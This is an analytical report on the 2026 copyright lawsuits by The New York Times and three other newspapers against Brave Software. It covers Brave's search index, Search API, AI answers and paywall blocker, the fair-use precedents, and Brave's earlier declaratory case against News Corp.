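# Brave Software's defense against the copyright suits by The New York Times and three other newspapers

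## The two lawsuits and the Brave products they concern

Brave Software is a San Francisco company that makes a web browser and a search engine, Brave Search. The browser blocks ads and tracking software by default. The search engine draws on web pages that Brave collects itself, and Brave also sells other companies access to that collection. On November 2, 2026, four American newspapers sued Brave over these products in two cases in Manhattan federal court (the Southern District of New York).

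The New York Times Company filed the first suit, case number 26-cv-9549. Stanciuc (2026), in *New York Times and three other US papers sue Brave*, reported that the companies behind the Chicago Tribune, the Orlando Sentinel and the New York Daily News filed the second, number 26-cv-9554, hours later. Rijo (2026), in *New York Times and three papers sue Brave over AI answers*, found that the same lawyer, Steven Lieberman of the Washington firm Rothwell, Figg, Ernst & Manbeck, signed both complaints, and that they share most of their wording. The Times case also covers the company's product review site, Wirecutter, and its sports site, The Athletic.

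In both complaints, the newspapers liken Brave to "a burglar that misappropriates the content of publishers, and an AI 'fence'", or dealer in stolen goods. The two terms correspond to separate acts in the case, taking the articles and selling them on, and a court could find the first lawful and the second unlawful.

The alleged buyers are Anthropic, Perplexity, Mistral, xAI and Cohere, which all develop AI models or products built on them. The newspapers sued none of them in these cases, as Radar Digital's *New York Times sues Brave over content used in AI* (2026) points out, and Brave is the only defendant in either. The Times is suing Perplexity separately, and all four papers are suing OpenAI, which is not among the five customers they name. Perplexity's communications chief, Jesse Dwyer, told The Verge that the Brave suit contained "disinformation". Brave had not replied to reporters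 by November 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *Brave Sued by NYT, Daily News, Tribune, Sentinel* (2026), and no court had ruled on any of the claims. The newspapers' account of Brave's conduct therefore consists of allegations, although Brave's documentation and sales pages confirm a fair amount about how the products work.

### One article's path through Brave's products

Suppose the Chicago Tribune publishes an investigation on its website behind a paywall, so that only subscribers can read the full text.

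A crawler is a program that follows links from page to page and copies what it finds. Brave runs one, and the newspapers allege that it copies their articles without giving publishers a name they can use to block it. The copied pages are analyzed and stored in the Brave index, from which Brave Search takes its results. Brave advertises an index of more than 30 billion pages in its sales listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, AWS's *Brave Search API*. A search engine consults its index when someone types a query because searching the live web would take far too long. It therefore needs a copy of the Tribune's article before anyone searches for it, and it keeps that copy even if nobody ever does.

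When a reader searches for the subject of the investigation, Brave Search shows a list of links, each with a snippet. A snippet is a short excerpt of the page that helps the reader decide whether to click. Snippets are already at issue in a separate case between Brave and News Corp, the publisher of The Wall Street Journal and the New York Post. Brave filed that case in California in March 2025, dropped it that June and refiled it in May 2026, asking the court to declare its search business lawful.

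Companies that pay Brave for search results use its Search API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one company's software request something from another's, so a customer's program can send a query and receive results without anyone opening a search page. According to Brave's documentation, *AI Search*, a request contains a token issued to the subscriber, a query of up to 600 characters or 75 words, and optional settings such as country and language. Brave describes the product as "pre-extracted web content" for AI systems, which means that Brave has already pulled the useful text out of the pages. The newest form of the service is called LLM Context, after the large language models (LLMs) that produce text in products such as ChatGPT. According to AlternativeTo's *Brave updates its Search API with a new LLM context endpoint*, Brave runs each query on its index, processes the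 top pages in real time and returns the relevant information in a compact format meant for a model. The Tribune's article can therefore reach a customer's software as text, with no visit to the Tribune's site. How much of the article arrives is a central factual dispute, and the Times alleges that in its own test the API returned nearly all of one story.

Evidence from outside the complaints links at least one of the five named customers, Anthropic, to Brave. In March 2025, the software developer Simon Willison noticed that Anthropic had added Brave Search to its list of subprocessors, the outside companies that handle data on its behalf. He then had Anthropic's model Claude search for facts about pelicans, and the ten results it cited exactly matched Brave's results for the same search (Willison, 2025, *Anthropic Trust Center*). This is good evidence that Claude's web search ran on Brave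 at the time, but it does not show how much text Brave sent with each result or what else Anthropic may have done with it.

Ask Brave answers users' questions in prose. Brave retrieves text from its index and passes it to an AI model, which writes the answer. Brave states that the service it sells to developers for this purpose also powers its own AI answers, tens of millions of them every day. Someone who asks about the Tribune's investigation may learn what it found without opening the article. The newspapers allege that Ask Brave also reproduces articles from behind their paywalls.

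Brave's browser fetches the Tribune's page from the Tribune's own site, as any browser does, without using the index. The newspapers object to the browser's "Paywall blocker" setting, which Brave allegedly promotes with the words "Bypass Paywalls" and, according to the passages of The Verge's report in Slashdot's *The New York Times Sues Brave Web Browser For AI Scraping* (2026), with the claim that it works on "hundreds of top publishers". They also object that the browser removes their advertisements while Brave sells advertising of its own. A ruling that Brave may index the web would not make either practice legally safer.

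### Grounding and training

The newspapers allege that AI companies use text from the Search API to train their models, to answer users' questions, or both. The two uses differ technically, and Brave has put considerable emphasis on the difference.

In training, a developer runs very large amounts of text through a model and adjusts the model's internal numerical settings, usually so that it gets better at predicting the text. The Tribune's article influences those settings, and the model can sometimes reproduce passages from it, but the model does not store the article as a file. Grounding, which engineers also call retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), does not change the settings. When a user asks a question, software retrieves relevant text and places it in the model's input next to the question, and the model uses that text to write its answer. This lets a model that finished training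 last year summarize an investigation published this morning.

Brave presents grounding as a cure for invented answers because it ties a model's output to web sources that a reader can check. It reports an F1 score of 94.1% on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The score combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly. In a blog post updated in June 2026, Brave also reports that its grounding data allowed cheaper models to beat ChatGPT, Google's AI Mode and Perplexity. Both results come from Brave, which sells the grounding data. The newspapers could also use these results against Brave, because the company is in effect telling customers that much of a good answer's value comes from the text it supplies and comparatively little from the model that rewrites it.

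Brave relied on the distinction between grounding and training in its 2025 complaint against News Corp, well before the Times and the other three papers sued. It conceded that publishers may license their work for training, but argued that this "is not the same thing Brave offers" (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2025). Brave said it offers the ability to run searches "at the point of inference", while a model is answering.

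Brave's marketing is in tension with the argument. In material that Stanciuc quotes, Brave says the most common uses of the API are training and grounding leading language models. Search Engine Journal's *Brave Announces AI Grounding API With Plans Starting At Free* also lists training foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build other products, among the API's uses. The newspapers also cite a November 2023 Brave blog post about Anthropic's use of the Search API to train Claude 2. According to the sentence that Bot Mutiny quotes from the complaint, the training was meant to improve Claude's output on retrieval queries, which could mean teaching the model to handle search results well, not necessarily supplying it with news. Even so, it was training, and Brave itself described it that way.

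### The five counts

A count is a separate legal claim within a complaint, so the newspapers can win on some counts and lose on others. Rijo lists the same five counts in both cases and links each to specific conduct.

| Count | What the newspapers allege | Product concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Direct copyright infringement | Brave copied their articles to build the index and delivered further copies to others | Brave index, Search API, Ask Brave, browser |
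| Contributory copyright infringement | Brave encouraged and supplied infringement by its AI customers and its users | Search API, and the products that readers use |
| Vicarious copyright infringement | Brave controls the products through which others infringe and profits from each API response | Mainly the Search API |
| Circumvention, under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) | Brave gets around the paywalls that control access to their articles | The browser's paywall blocker |
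| Unjust enrichment, under New York law | Brave blocks their advertisements, sells its own and keeps the gain | The browser's ad blocking and Brave's advertising business |

The Times very probably pleads all five claims, though press accounts differ. Stanciuc, who reviewed the three papers' complaint, counts five claims there but, relying on the legal news service MLex, attributes only "copyright and DMCA claims" to the Times. Rijo, who quotes from both complaints, reports that both describe the unjust enrichment count as one that "does not depend on any copying, reproduction, or distribution" of the newspapers' work. The Times would have had no reason to include that description if it had left the count out. Rijo's account is also more specific, and a one-line summary could easily omit a claim under state law.

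Contributory and vicarious infringement make one party liable for another's infringement. Contributory infringement depends on what Brave knew and encouraged. Vicarious infringement requires that Brave had the power to control the infringing activity and a direct financial interest in it, whether or not it knew of the infringement. Both counts require an underlying infringement by someone else, here an AI customer or a user. To win on the Search API under either theory, the newspapers must prove that a company such as Anthropic or Perplexity infringed. Because the AI companies are not parties to the suits, Brave will have to argue that its customers did not infringe.

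The circumvention count has two parts because section 1201 prohibits both getting around an access control and supplying tools designed to do so. Neither part requires proof that anyone made an infringing copy. The unjust enrichment count is even less tied to copyright, since it seeks money that Brave earned and, the newspapers argue, cannot fairly keep. The newspapers stated firmly that this count does not depend on copying, and they had reason to, because federal copyright law preempts, or displaces, state-law claims that merely repeat a copyright claim.

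### Fair use

The obvious defense to the three infringement counts is fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without a license. Section 107 of the Copyright Act directs courts to weigh four factors together:

- **The purpose and character of the use.** A court asks what the copier does with the work and whether the use is commercial.
- **The nature of the copied work.** Factual writing, including most news, gets weaker protection than fiction or art.
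- **The amount taken.** A court considers how much of the work the copier used, and whether that part was the heart of it.
- **The effect on the market.** A court asks whether the copying harms the sale or licensing of the original, above all by serving as a substitute for it.

Much of the argument in AI cases concerns the first fair use factor, particularly whether a use is transformative. A transformative use has a different purpose or character from the original, and the greater the difference, the more the first factor favors the copier. The Tribune publishes its investigation to tell readers what happened. An index has a different purpose, which is to help people find pages. An AI answer that tells readers what the Tribune found has a purpose much closer to the newspaper's.

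A court may therefore have to decide fair use several times for the same article. The index holds a complete copy that the public never sees, a snippet shows a small part of the text to everyone, and the Search API sends what may be a long passage to a business that pays for it. The fair use factors could weigh differently at each stage. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World, Brave's 2025 complaint against News Corp argued that news articles are "heavily factual", that snippets amount to a small percentage of each work and that publishers benefit from the existence of a search engine. Brave can still make these arguments in New York. The argument about small percentages applies well to ordinary snippets but not to the full copy in the index, and it would not apply to the API's output either if the Times's account of its test is correct.

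Fair use gives Brave little help on the other two counts. Section 1201 has its own list of exceptions, which does not include fair use. The unjust enrichment claim, as the newspapers frame it, does not involve copying, so there is nothing for fair use to excuse. Even if Brave wins on search and AI, it could still face trial over its browser.

### What the newspapers want, and what they asked for before suing

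The newspapers are asking for a court order to stop the practices and for money, including the advertising revenue that Brave earned while blocking their ads. Katz (2026) reported in *New York Times, Chicago Tribune Sue Brave Over AI Copyright Claims* that they argue Brave threatens their income from subscriptions, advertising and licensing. These kinds of income correspond roughly to Brave's products. A reader who can bypass a paywall, or get the substance of an article from Ask Brave, has less reason to subscribe. The ad blocker affects advertising income, and an AI company that can buy article text from Brave has less reason to license it from the newspaper.

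The Times also says it tried to settle the matter without a lawsuit. Its spokesperson, Graham James, said in a statement that Brave had "ignored repeated requests by The Times to stop its infringing conduct". If the Times can document these requests, Brave would find it hard to deny knowing that the Times objected, which bears on contributory infringement. The requests could also support a finding that any infringement was willful, which would raise the damages. In the statement, James did not say when the Times made the requests, what it asked for, or how it made them.

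The statement is also about the Times alone. In the part of their complaint that Slashdot quotes, the other three papers allege that Brave "has never asked for the Publishers' permission" to visit their sites or copy from them, and has never paid them. This does not establish that they told Brave to stop before they sued, so the argument from Brave's knowledge is weaker for them unless they can produce letters of their own.

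After News Corp sent it a cease-and-desist letter, Brave (2025) asked a federal court in San Francisco to declare that it had not infringed any copyright or breached any contract, and that News Corp was misusing its own copyrights.

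## What Brave has said since the suits, and where its legal position is written down

There is still no known public reply to the newspapers' suits from Brave, its chief executive Brendan Eich or its lawyers. Novaknown's *New York Times Sues Brave Over Selling Its Articles to AI Companies* (2026), published on November 11, gives several paragraphs to Brave's side, but they use only material that predates the suits: a company statement from July 2023, a 2015 appeals court ruling in favor of Google, the general practice of search engines and newspapers, and Brave's own litigation against News Corp. This finding is provisional, because Eich may have posted something that the press missed, and Brave's lawyers may since have filed a first response in Manhattan.

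Some of the coverage overstates how much Brave has said. Novaknown writes in the present tense that Brave "says it is doing what every search engine does". Brave has not agreed to any facts in these cases, although Novaknown writes that both sides agree on the facts. When Brave described its products to the California court in 2025, it denied that its search results give anyone the full text of a page, which is close to the opposite of what the Times alleges about its test of the Search API.

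For now, the News Corp case is the best guide to Brave's defense. It involves the same index, the same API and an earlier version of the same AI answers. It does not involve the browser, so no comparable document covers the paywall blocker or the advertising money.

### The News Corp case from 2025 to 2026

News Corp's lawyers wrote to Eich on February 27, 2025, in a letter that Brave Software's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment* (2025) quotes at length. News Corp objected to Brave's copying of its websites into the index "without identifying itself and without authorization", to the AI-written summaries, and to the verbatim excerpts that Brave sold to AI companies. It told Brave to stop, demanded payment for past use and gave the company 14 days to agree. *News Corp Sued by Brave Software, A Google Search Engine Rival* (Stempel, 2025) quotes a passage in which News Corp wrote that Brave's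 conduct "harms content creators", including journalists and editors.

News Corp also asked for the names of the AI firms that had obtained its articles through Brave, the names and internet addresses of Brave's crawlers, any limits on how much text went into an excerpt, the terms of Brave's contracts with customers, and the number of people who had received summaries containing its text. The Times and the other three papers will want much the same information. They are better placed to get it than the sender of a letter, because a party to a lawsuit can usually compel its opponent to hand over relevant records.

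By News Corp's account, Brave never answered the letter. Brave sued on March 12, 2025, the thirteenth day, asking for a declaratory judgment. Such a suit lets a company threatened with litigation ask a court whether its conduct is lawful without waiting for the other side to file. It also lets the company choose the court. Brave chose its home city, San Francisco. News Corp might well have preferred Manhattan, since it is based in New York and was already suing Perplexity there. The Times filed first, in its own city, so Brave did not get to choose the court in that case.

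At about the same time, Brave apparently removed News Corp's websites from its search results. News Corp's *Defendants' Answer and Counterclaims* (2026) alleges this "on information and belief", which means that News Corp believes it but cannot confirm it first-hand. News Corp regards the removal as a tactic to limit damages. It says that Brave has never promised to make the removal permanent, or to stop copying News Corp articles that appear on other people's sites.

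The removal helps Brave by weakening any claim that publishers are powerless, since a publisher that objects strongly enough can evidently get its sites out of the Brave index. But it also hurts Brave, because if Brave could remove News Corp's sites within two weeks, it could presumably have done the same for the Times, which says it repeatedly asked Brave to stop. News Corp alleged in July 2026 that Brave was still delivering Times articles through its AI answers and its extra snippets, the longer excerpts it supplied to paying API customers.

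In June 2025 the two sides agreed to dismiss the case before any judge had ruled on the merits. ChatGPT Is Eating the World quotes their agreement, which dismissed all of Brave's claims "without prejudice", meaning that Brave could bring them again. According to News Corp, the purpose was to negotiate a license, and after nearly a year of talks it believed it had a deal, but Brave "walked away". In the part of its answer where it had to admit or deny Brave's account, News Corp admitted only that the parties had communicated and had not resolved their dispute.

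The talks probably do Brave little legal harm. In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court observed that someone who asks for a license may want to avoid a lawsuit and is not necessarily conceding that the law requires a license. Federal evidence rules also keep most settlement discussions out of a trial. But Brave spent months discussing the price of news, so in practice it would struggle to maintain that a license is unthinkable.

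Brave sued again on May 19, 2026, in the same federal district. The case, number 4:26-cv-04758, is now before Judge Jon S. Tigar in Oakland. Bloomberg Law's *News Corp., Dow Jones Sued by Browser Seeking to Avoid IP Claims* (2026) reported that Brave wanted an order declaring its indexing and summaries to be fair use. The article dates News Corp's letter to "February", which suggests February 2026, but both sides' filings put it in February 2025.

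News Corp filed its answer on July 21, 2026. Two of its companies, Dow Jones, which publishes The Wall Street Journal, and NYP Holdings, which owns the New York Post, added counterclaims against Brave. These are part of the case Brave had started, although *News Corp accuses search engine Brave of AI copyright infringement* (Tani, 2026) presented them as a new lawsuit by News Corp. The two companies allege two counts of copyright infringement, one over the articles Brave copied to build its products for business customers and the other over the text those products send out. They want up to $150,000 in statutory damages for each infringement and the destruction of any index that Brave cannot show to be free of their articles. News Corp's British and Australian companies asked the court to dismiss Brave's suit against them.

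News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, said in a statement that Brave's business was "tacky tech trafficking" and had to end if journalism was to have a sustainable future (Stempel, 2026).

ChatGPT Is Eating the World's tracker of AI copyright cases lists the counterclaims as the most recent step. Federal rules gave Brave 21 days to answer them or ask the court to dismiss them, unless it obtained more time, so the court's file very likely contains a response by now. That response would be Brave's latest statement of its defenses, but its contents are unconfirmed, as is any ruling Judge Tigar may have made since July.

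### The three declarations

Brave asked for three declarations in 2025 and the same three in 2026. News Corp's answer, which responds to the second complaint paragraph by paragraph, shows the 2026 requests.

The first is that Brave has not infringed any copyright, because running a search engine and supplying its results to chatbots is fair use. The second is that News Corp has committed copyright misuse, which would prevent it from enforcing its copyrights against Brave's indexing, summaries and snippets even if Brave had infringed them.

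The third is that Brave has not broken the terms of service on News Corp's websites, which prohibit "scraping", or automated extraction of data. Brave Software argued preemption, because News Corp was using contract law to control the copying of articles. It also said that it had never agreed to the terms, and that no contract had formed whether the terms supposedly bind anyone who visits a site (browse-wrap) or ask visitors to click a button to accept (click-wrap). Finally, it argued that the terms were take-it-or-leave-it conditions contrary to public policy.

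This third declaration matters much less now. News Corp accused Brave of breach of contract in its letter but not in its counterclaims, and none of the five counts in New York is for breach of contract. Brave may still be able to use the preemption argument in New York against the unjust enrichment count, but that would be a new use of the argument, and Brave is not known to have tried it.

Brave also reminded the California court that Congress gave search engines a safe harbor from copyright liability in 1998, as part of the DMCA. Brave cited the safe harbor as evidence of how much Congress valued search, but did not request a declaration under it. That was probably prudent, because the safe harbor protects services that refer users to infringing material elsewhere on the internet, and it is much less clear that it covers copies the search engine makes itself.

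### The competition argument

Brave's complaint begins with its account of the search market. According to the company, Google has nearly 90% of the market and Microsoft's Bing has most of the rest. Brave said that alternatives such as Yahoo and DuckDuckGo largely show Bing's results under their own names, citing Judge Amit Mehta's August 2024 decision that found Google to be an illegal monopolist. By this account, Brave is the only other American company with a large search index of its own. Brave put its market share at less than 1% after more than ten years of development.

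A search index holds pages from a very large number of copyright owners. Brave argues that if each of them can demand payment for indexing, or sue for statutory damages, a new search engine would need an enormous amount of money before it had any users. Google and Microsoft could afford this, but a newcomer could not. In Brave's view, a rule that publishers sought to protect journalism would therefore give permanent control of search to the two companies that already dominate it.

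Brave extended the argument to AI. Google and Microsoft can ground their chatbots in results from their own indexes, but independent developers have to get results from someone else. Brave cited a March 2023 report that Microsoft had told rival chatbot makers to stop using Bing's data, and named Cohere, Mistral, Perplexity and You.com as companies that had come to Brave for an affordable alternative. If News Corp could shut off that supply, independent developers would have to depend on their largest competitors. Brave also noted that News Corp "partners" with Google, which implied a motive that Brave did not directly allege.

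Brave's 2025 complaint doesn't estimate what licensing would cost, but the prices Novaknown compiled from other deals support Brave's position. OpenAI agreed to pay News Corp more than $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, and Amazon reportedly pays the Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Brave's annual revenue is reportedly around $100 million. Two licenses at these prices would take roughly three quarters of it, before Brave paid any of the thousands of other publishers. The comparison exaggerates the problem somewhat, since OpenAI and Amazon are much bigger buyers and probably bought broader rights than a search company needs. Even so, it seems right that a general duty to license would be far harder on Brave than on Google.

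Events after March 2025 are less favorable to Brave. If News Corp is correct about the delisting, Brave dropped one of the world's largest news publishers from its results and kept operating. In a February 2026 blog post that News Corp quotes, Brave described the growth of its Search API as "exponential". A search engine can evidently survive the loss of one big publisher, but Brave's argument depends on the possibility that it would not survive the loss of most of them.

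Another difficulty is legal, since competition in search is not one of the four fair use factors. Courts can consider the public benefit of a use, as the Supreme Court did in *Google v. Oracle* (2021) when it allowed Google to reuse parts of a programming interface in Android. A third independent search index is plausibly a public benefit, but this would be one consideration among several. It would also support the index more than anything else Brave does, because a company can compete with Google without offering a paywall blocker, for example.

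As far as is known, Brave has not made the competition argument against the four newspapers, and the argument would need some changes if it did. Brave accused News Corp of targeting a small company while leaving Google and Microsoft alone. The New York plaintiffs have a good answer to that, because they are already suing Microsoft alongside OpenAI. Rijo reports that both companies and five groups of news plaintiffs asked for judgment without a trial in September 2026, in litigation covering more than 10.8 million works. The argument also fits the New York case better than the California one in one respect, because News Corp says it does not object to ordinary search, whereas the newspapers' first count covers the copying that created the Brave index.

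### Copyright misuse

Copyright misuse is a defense that judges developed, and the Copyright Act does not mention it. In general, a defendant must show that the owner has used its copyright to gain control over something the copyright does not cover, or has otherwise used it against the public policy that justifies copyright. If the defense succeeds, the owner keeps its copyright but cannot enforce it until the misuse and its effects have ended.

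The leading copyright misuse cases involve restrictive contracts. In *Lasercomb v. Reynolds* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to enforce the copyright in a program for designing cutting dies because the owner's standard license prohibited customers from developing competing software. In *Practice Management v. American Medical Association* (1997), the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, found misuse because the association had licensed its medical billing codes to a government agency on condition that the agency use no rival system. Neither court required proof that the owner had broken antitrust law. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, has defined the defense much less clearly.

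Brave Software advanced two theories of misuse. The first was that News Corp was using the threat of "company-killing" damages to prevent fair use, or to make Brave pay for it. This argument is close to circular. If Brave's conduct is fair use, Brave wins without the misuse defense, and if it isn't, News Corp may well have been owed the money it asked for. Copyright owners send demand letters all the time, and a court would be taking a considerable step if it treated one as misuse because the owner's legal position later turned out to be wrong.

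The second theory is stronger. Copyright protects how a journalist writes a story but not the facts in it. Brave pointed out that News Corp demanded payment for its "content" without separating the protected parts from the unprotected ones, and that its terms of service restrict both alike. This argument has some judicial support. In *Assessment Technologies v. WIREdata* (2003), a dispute over public property-tax data stored in a copyrighted database, the Seventh Circuit suggested that an owner might commit misuse by suing to control data that copyright clearly does not protect, in the hope that a weaker opponent would settle. But Brave's evidence is mainly the broad wording of a letter and some website terms. In the counterclaims that followed, News Corp relied on registered copyrights in its newspapers and complained of verbatim or nearly verbatim text, which is a much more conventional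 claim.

News Corp denied the misuse claim and said Brave had misdescribed the whole dispute. It wrote that it had "never objected to lawful search engine activity" and that Brave's "traditional search engine" was a strawman. It described lawful search as a service that crawls openly, so that websites can block it, and shows excerpts of about 50 words with links to the source. It said it had not objected when Brave Search launched in that general form. It opposed a hidden crawler and the sale of much longer excerpts to AI companies, in competition with its own licenses to OpenAI and Meta. It also said it had never refused to license its articles, even to Brave.

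This is a strong reply to the competition argument, but it is not entirely consistent with what News Corp has asked for. The letter, as Brave quotes it, criticized the scraping that built the index and the summaries shown to ordinary users. The counterclaims are narrower and cover only the products Brave sells to businesses. But those products use the same index as Brave Search, and News Corp wants the court to order the destruction of any index that may still contain its articles. Brave could presumably comply by deleting the articles and proving it had done so. If it could not prove this, it would lose the index that ordinary search depends on, even though the counterclaims supposedly leave ordinary search alone.

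Brave can also argue copyright misuse in New York, but it would need different facts. The defense depends on how a particular copyright owner has behaved, so a finding against News Corp would not affect the Times's copyrights or the Tribune's. The Times has not published its requests to Brave. If it asked Brave only to stop copying its articles, Brave would have very little basis for claiming misuse.

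### How far the California filings count in New York

There are good reasons to take the filings seriously as evidence of what Brave thinks. Lawyers who sign a complaint must have a reasonable basis for it and can face sanctions if they do not, which is not true of a blog post. Brave also had 14 months between its two suits in which to reconsider, and returned with the same three requests. Its 2025 complaint already covers much of what the newspapers now allege:

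| Accusation in the newspapers' suits | Brave's position in its 2025 complaint against News Corp |
|---|---|
| Brave copies articles into its index | All search engines must do this, and it is fair use |
| Brave sells article text through the Search API | A chatbot takes the place of a human searcher and gets up to five excerpts per website, each of at most 300 characters |
| Brave's AI answers replace the articles | The summaries are short and link to their sources, and Google and Bing offer similar ones |
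| Publishers cannot identify or block the crawler | Brave shows content only from sites that Google also indexes and respects "noindex" tags; it gave no reason for not identifying the crawler |
| The browser gets around paywalls | Nothing on the browser; Brave said only that it does not index pages behind a paywall |
| The browser blocks ads while Brave sells its own | Nothing |

The second row may already be out of date. Brave described the Search API as it stood in March 2025, and Novaknown says the AI Grounding API launched in August 2025. A limit of 300 characters per excerpt conflicts with the Times's allegation that it received almost an entire article, so either the product had changed or one of the two descriptions is wrong. News Corp disputes the limit even for the earlier period, alleging that single excerpts ran from 150 to 260 words.

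Brave is free to change its position. A party's concession in a complaint can bind it in that case, but in another case the concession is only evidence, which the newspapers may quote and Brave may explain or contradict. Courts sometimes hold a party to a position it took in earlier litigation, usually because the party persuaded the earlier court to accept that position. Brave has no known ruling in its favor, so that rule is unlikely to apply.

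The New York judge does not have to follow Judge Tigar's decisions either, because federal trial judges do not bind one another and the two courts are under different appeals courts. A California judgment could still hurt Brave in New York more than it could help. If Brave lost, the newspapers could ask the New York court to hold it to the result on any issue that was the same in both cases. Brave could not use a win to bind the newspapers, because they were not parties to the California case and had no chance to argue it. Fair use depends heavily on the particular work and use, so few of the legal questions would match exactly. A factual finding about how Brave built its index, or how much text the Search API sent to customers, would carry over more easily.

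## Whether copying web pages into a search index is fair use

In their first count, the newspapers allege that Brave infringed their copyrights by copying pages to build its index, whatever it did with the copies afterwards. Brave's defense is fair use, which it argued against News Corp in March 2025 and again in May 2026. Nobody has reported that it has made this argument against the newspapers yet.

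The California court will not rule on the fair use argument. In a filing on December 2, 2026, Brave and News Corp agreed to dismiss all their claims against each other, as Katz (2026) reported in *News Corp Ends Legal Battle With Brave Over AI Copyright Claims*. The dismissal is with prejudice, so neither side can bring the same claims again, and the terms were not disclosed. Brave no longer risks a loss in California that could count against it in New York, but it has given up the chance of a favorable ruling from a court it had chosen. If a judge ever decides whether the Brave index is lawful, it will most likely be in the newspapers' suits.

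### Brave's argument against News Corp

The 2025 complaint rests the defense on five claims about how search works.

Brave's most basic argument is that it needed to copy pages into an index "like any other search engine".

Brave argued that storing articles so that people can find them is transformative under the first fair use factor, the purpose of the use. It pointed out that none of the News Corp companies runs a search engine.

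On the second factor, the nature of the copied work, Brave said that news articles are largely factual. On the third, the amount taken, it said that it uses no more of an article than it needs to run a search engine and respond to queries. According to Brave, a snippet has at most 300 characters and represents, on average, less than 1% of the content it comes from. Brave said that a person who searches gets one snippet for each website in the results, that a chatbot searching through the API may get up to five, and that search results never contain the full text of a page.

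The last claim concerns the fourth factor, the effect on the market. Brave's results name and link to their sources, and Brave said that it therefore sends publishers readers to whom they can show advertisements or sell subscriptions.

Brave concluded that all four fair use factors favor it. It cited "decades of legal precedent" without naming a decision, which is normal in a complaint, where a party states its facts and usually leaves case law for later briefs. The May 2026 complaint took the same approach. In the passages News Corp quoted in its answer, Brave said the publisher was attacking its "core, traditional search engine product" and "the most basic function of a search engine".

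### The precedents for search

Any defense of a search index relies mainly on four appeals court decisions. In each, the defendant copied whole works without permission and won, at least on the claims about search.

Leslie Kelly photographed the American West and showed the pictures on his websites. Arriba Soft ran an image search engine whose crawler downloaded full-size images, made low-resolution thumbnails from them and then deleted the full-size files. In *Kelly v. Arriba Soft* (2003), the Ninth Circuit held that the thumbnails were fair use. Kelly had made his pictures for people to look at, while the thumbnails helped people find images on the web. Arriba had copied each picture whole, but the court accepted that this was necessary because users would struggle to recognize a picture from part of it. An enlarged thumbnail was also a poor substitute for the original. Arriba had displayed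 Kelly's full-size pictures too, by linking to them, and the court did not decide whether that was lawful.

*Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007) was mainly about Google's image search. Perfect 10 sold nude photographs to subscribers, and other websites reposted them without permission. Google's crawler found these copies, stored thumbnails of them on Google's servers and linked to the full-size versions on the other sites. The Ninth Circuit wrote that a search engine turns an image into a "pointer directing a user to a source of information". The facts were less favorable to Google than those in *Kelly* had been to Arriba, because Perfect 10 also licensed reduced-size pictures for mobile phones, and Google's free thumbnails might replace them. The court still found the use fair because there was no evidence that anyone had downloaded the thumbnails for a phone.

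The Second Circuit's cases concern books. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), a group of research universities had pooled digital scans of more than ten million works from their libraries. For books still in copyright, a search listed the pages containing a word and how often it appeared on each, but showed none of the text. The court called a full-text searchable database a "quintessentially transformative use". It accepted that the universities had to copy and keep whole books for this. It also held that only harm from substitution counts as market harm, so the authors could not object to losing license fees that the libraries might have paid to make the books searchable.

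Google had made most of those scans, and it used its own copies in Google Books, which covered more than 20 million books and did show text. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), the Second Circuit held that this was fair use too. Judge Pierre Leval, whose 1990 article introduced the idea of transformative use, wrote in the opinion that the case "tests the boundaries of fair use". Google stayed within those boundaries largely because searchers could get so little text. When the plaintiffs tried to extract as much of a book as they could, a great deal of work produced only scattered fragments amounting to no more than 16% of it.

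### What changes in Manhattan

*Kelly* and *Perfect 10* are about crawling the web, as Brave does, but they are Ninth Circuit decisions, which bind federal judges in California and are only persuasive authority in New York. This is awkward for Brave because the Second Circuit decisions that bind the Manhattan court are about printed books that libraries had acquired and handed over for scanning. Brave took its copies from websites, including the newspapers' own, and the newspapers deny ever giving permission. They also allege that paywalled articles appear in the output of Brave's products, whereas Brave told the California court that it indexes only pages open to everyone.

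When the Second Circuit allowed an index of books, its reasoning was about search and hardly depended on the books being on paper. The court has also cited the Ninth Circuit's search decisions with approval. A Manhattan judge therefore seems unlikely to reject an index of web pages merely because the pages were already digital.

The New York law is better for Brave on whether a search engine may keep full copies of the pages it indexes. The core of a search index is a list of words and the pages on which each word appears. The list is enough to find a page, but an engine that shows an excerpt matched to the query generally needs the page's text as well. Brave does not state in its complaint how much of that text its index keeps. News Corp alleged, on information and belief, that Brave stored full copies of News Corp's article pages. Under *Kelly* alone, a publisher could argue that a search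 engine should discard the full copy once it has analyzed it, as Arriba did. But the Second Circuit allowed HathiTrust and Google to keep their full copies.

But the Second Circuit allowed Google to copy whole books because it showed the public little of their text. When Judge Leval considered the amount taken, he gave less weight to how much Google had copied than to how much it made available to people who might use the text in place of the book. The lawfulness of storing a complete copy therefore depends partly on what the company makes available from it, and Brave resembles Google Books only partly in that respect.

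| | Google Books in 2015 | Brave |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a snippet | Usually an eighth of a book page | At most 300 characters, by Brave's account in 2025 |
| Snippets per search | Up to three for each book | One per website for a person and up to five for a chatbot, by Brave's account in 2025 |
| Text that never appears in snippets | One snippet on every page and one whole page in ten, or roughly a fifth of the book | Brave described no such block |
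| Works that a single snippet might replace | No snippets at all from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems | Brave described no such exclusion |
| Most text that an opponent extracted | 16% of a book | 1,291 of the 1,295 words of one article, in the Times's test of the Search API |

In the first two rows, Brave's ordinary search results look about as restrained as Google's. The last row comes from an allegation about the API, which Rijo took from the Times's complaint, and doesn't describe what a person sees on a results page. The third and fourth rows matter more for ordinary search than they might seem to. Google kept its snippets short, but it also tried to prevent anyone from reassembling a book from them, and it turned them off where a short excerpt might be all that a reader wanted.

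The Second Circuit has since clarified the limits of *Google Books*. In *Hachette v. Internet Archive* (2024), it rejected a fair use defense from a nonprofit that scanned printed books and lent out the scans. The Internet Archive gave people the books themselves, not just information about them as Google had. Brave's ordinary search results are plainly closer to what Google did.

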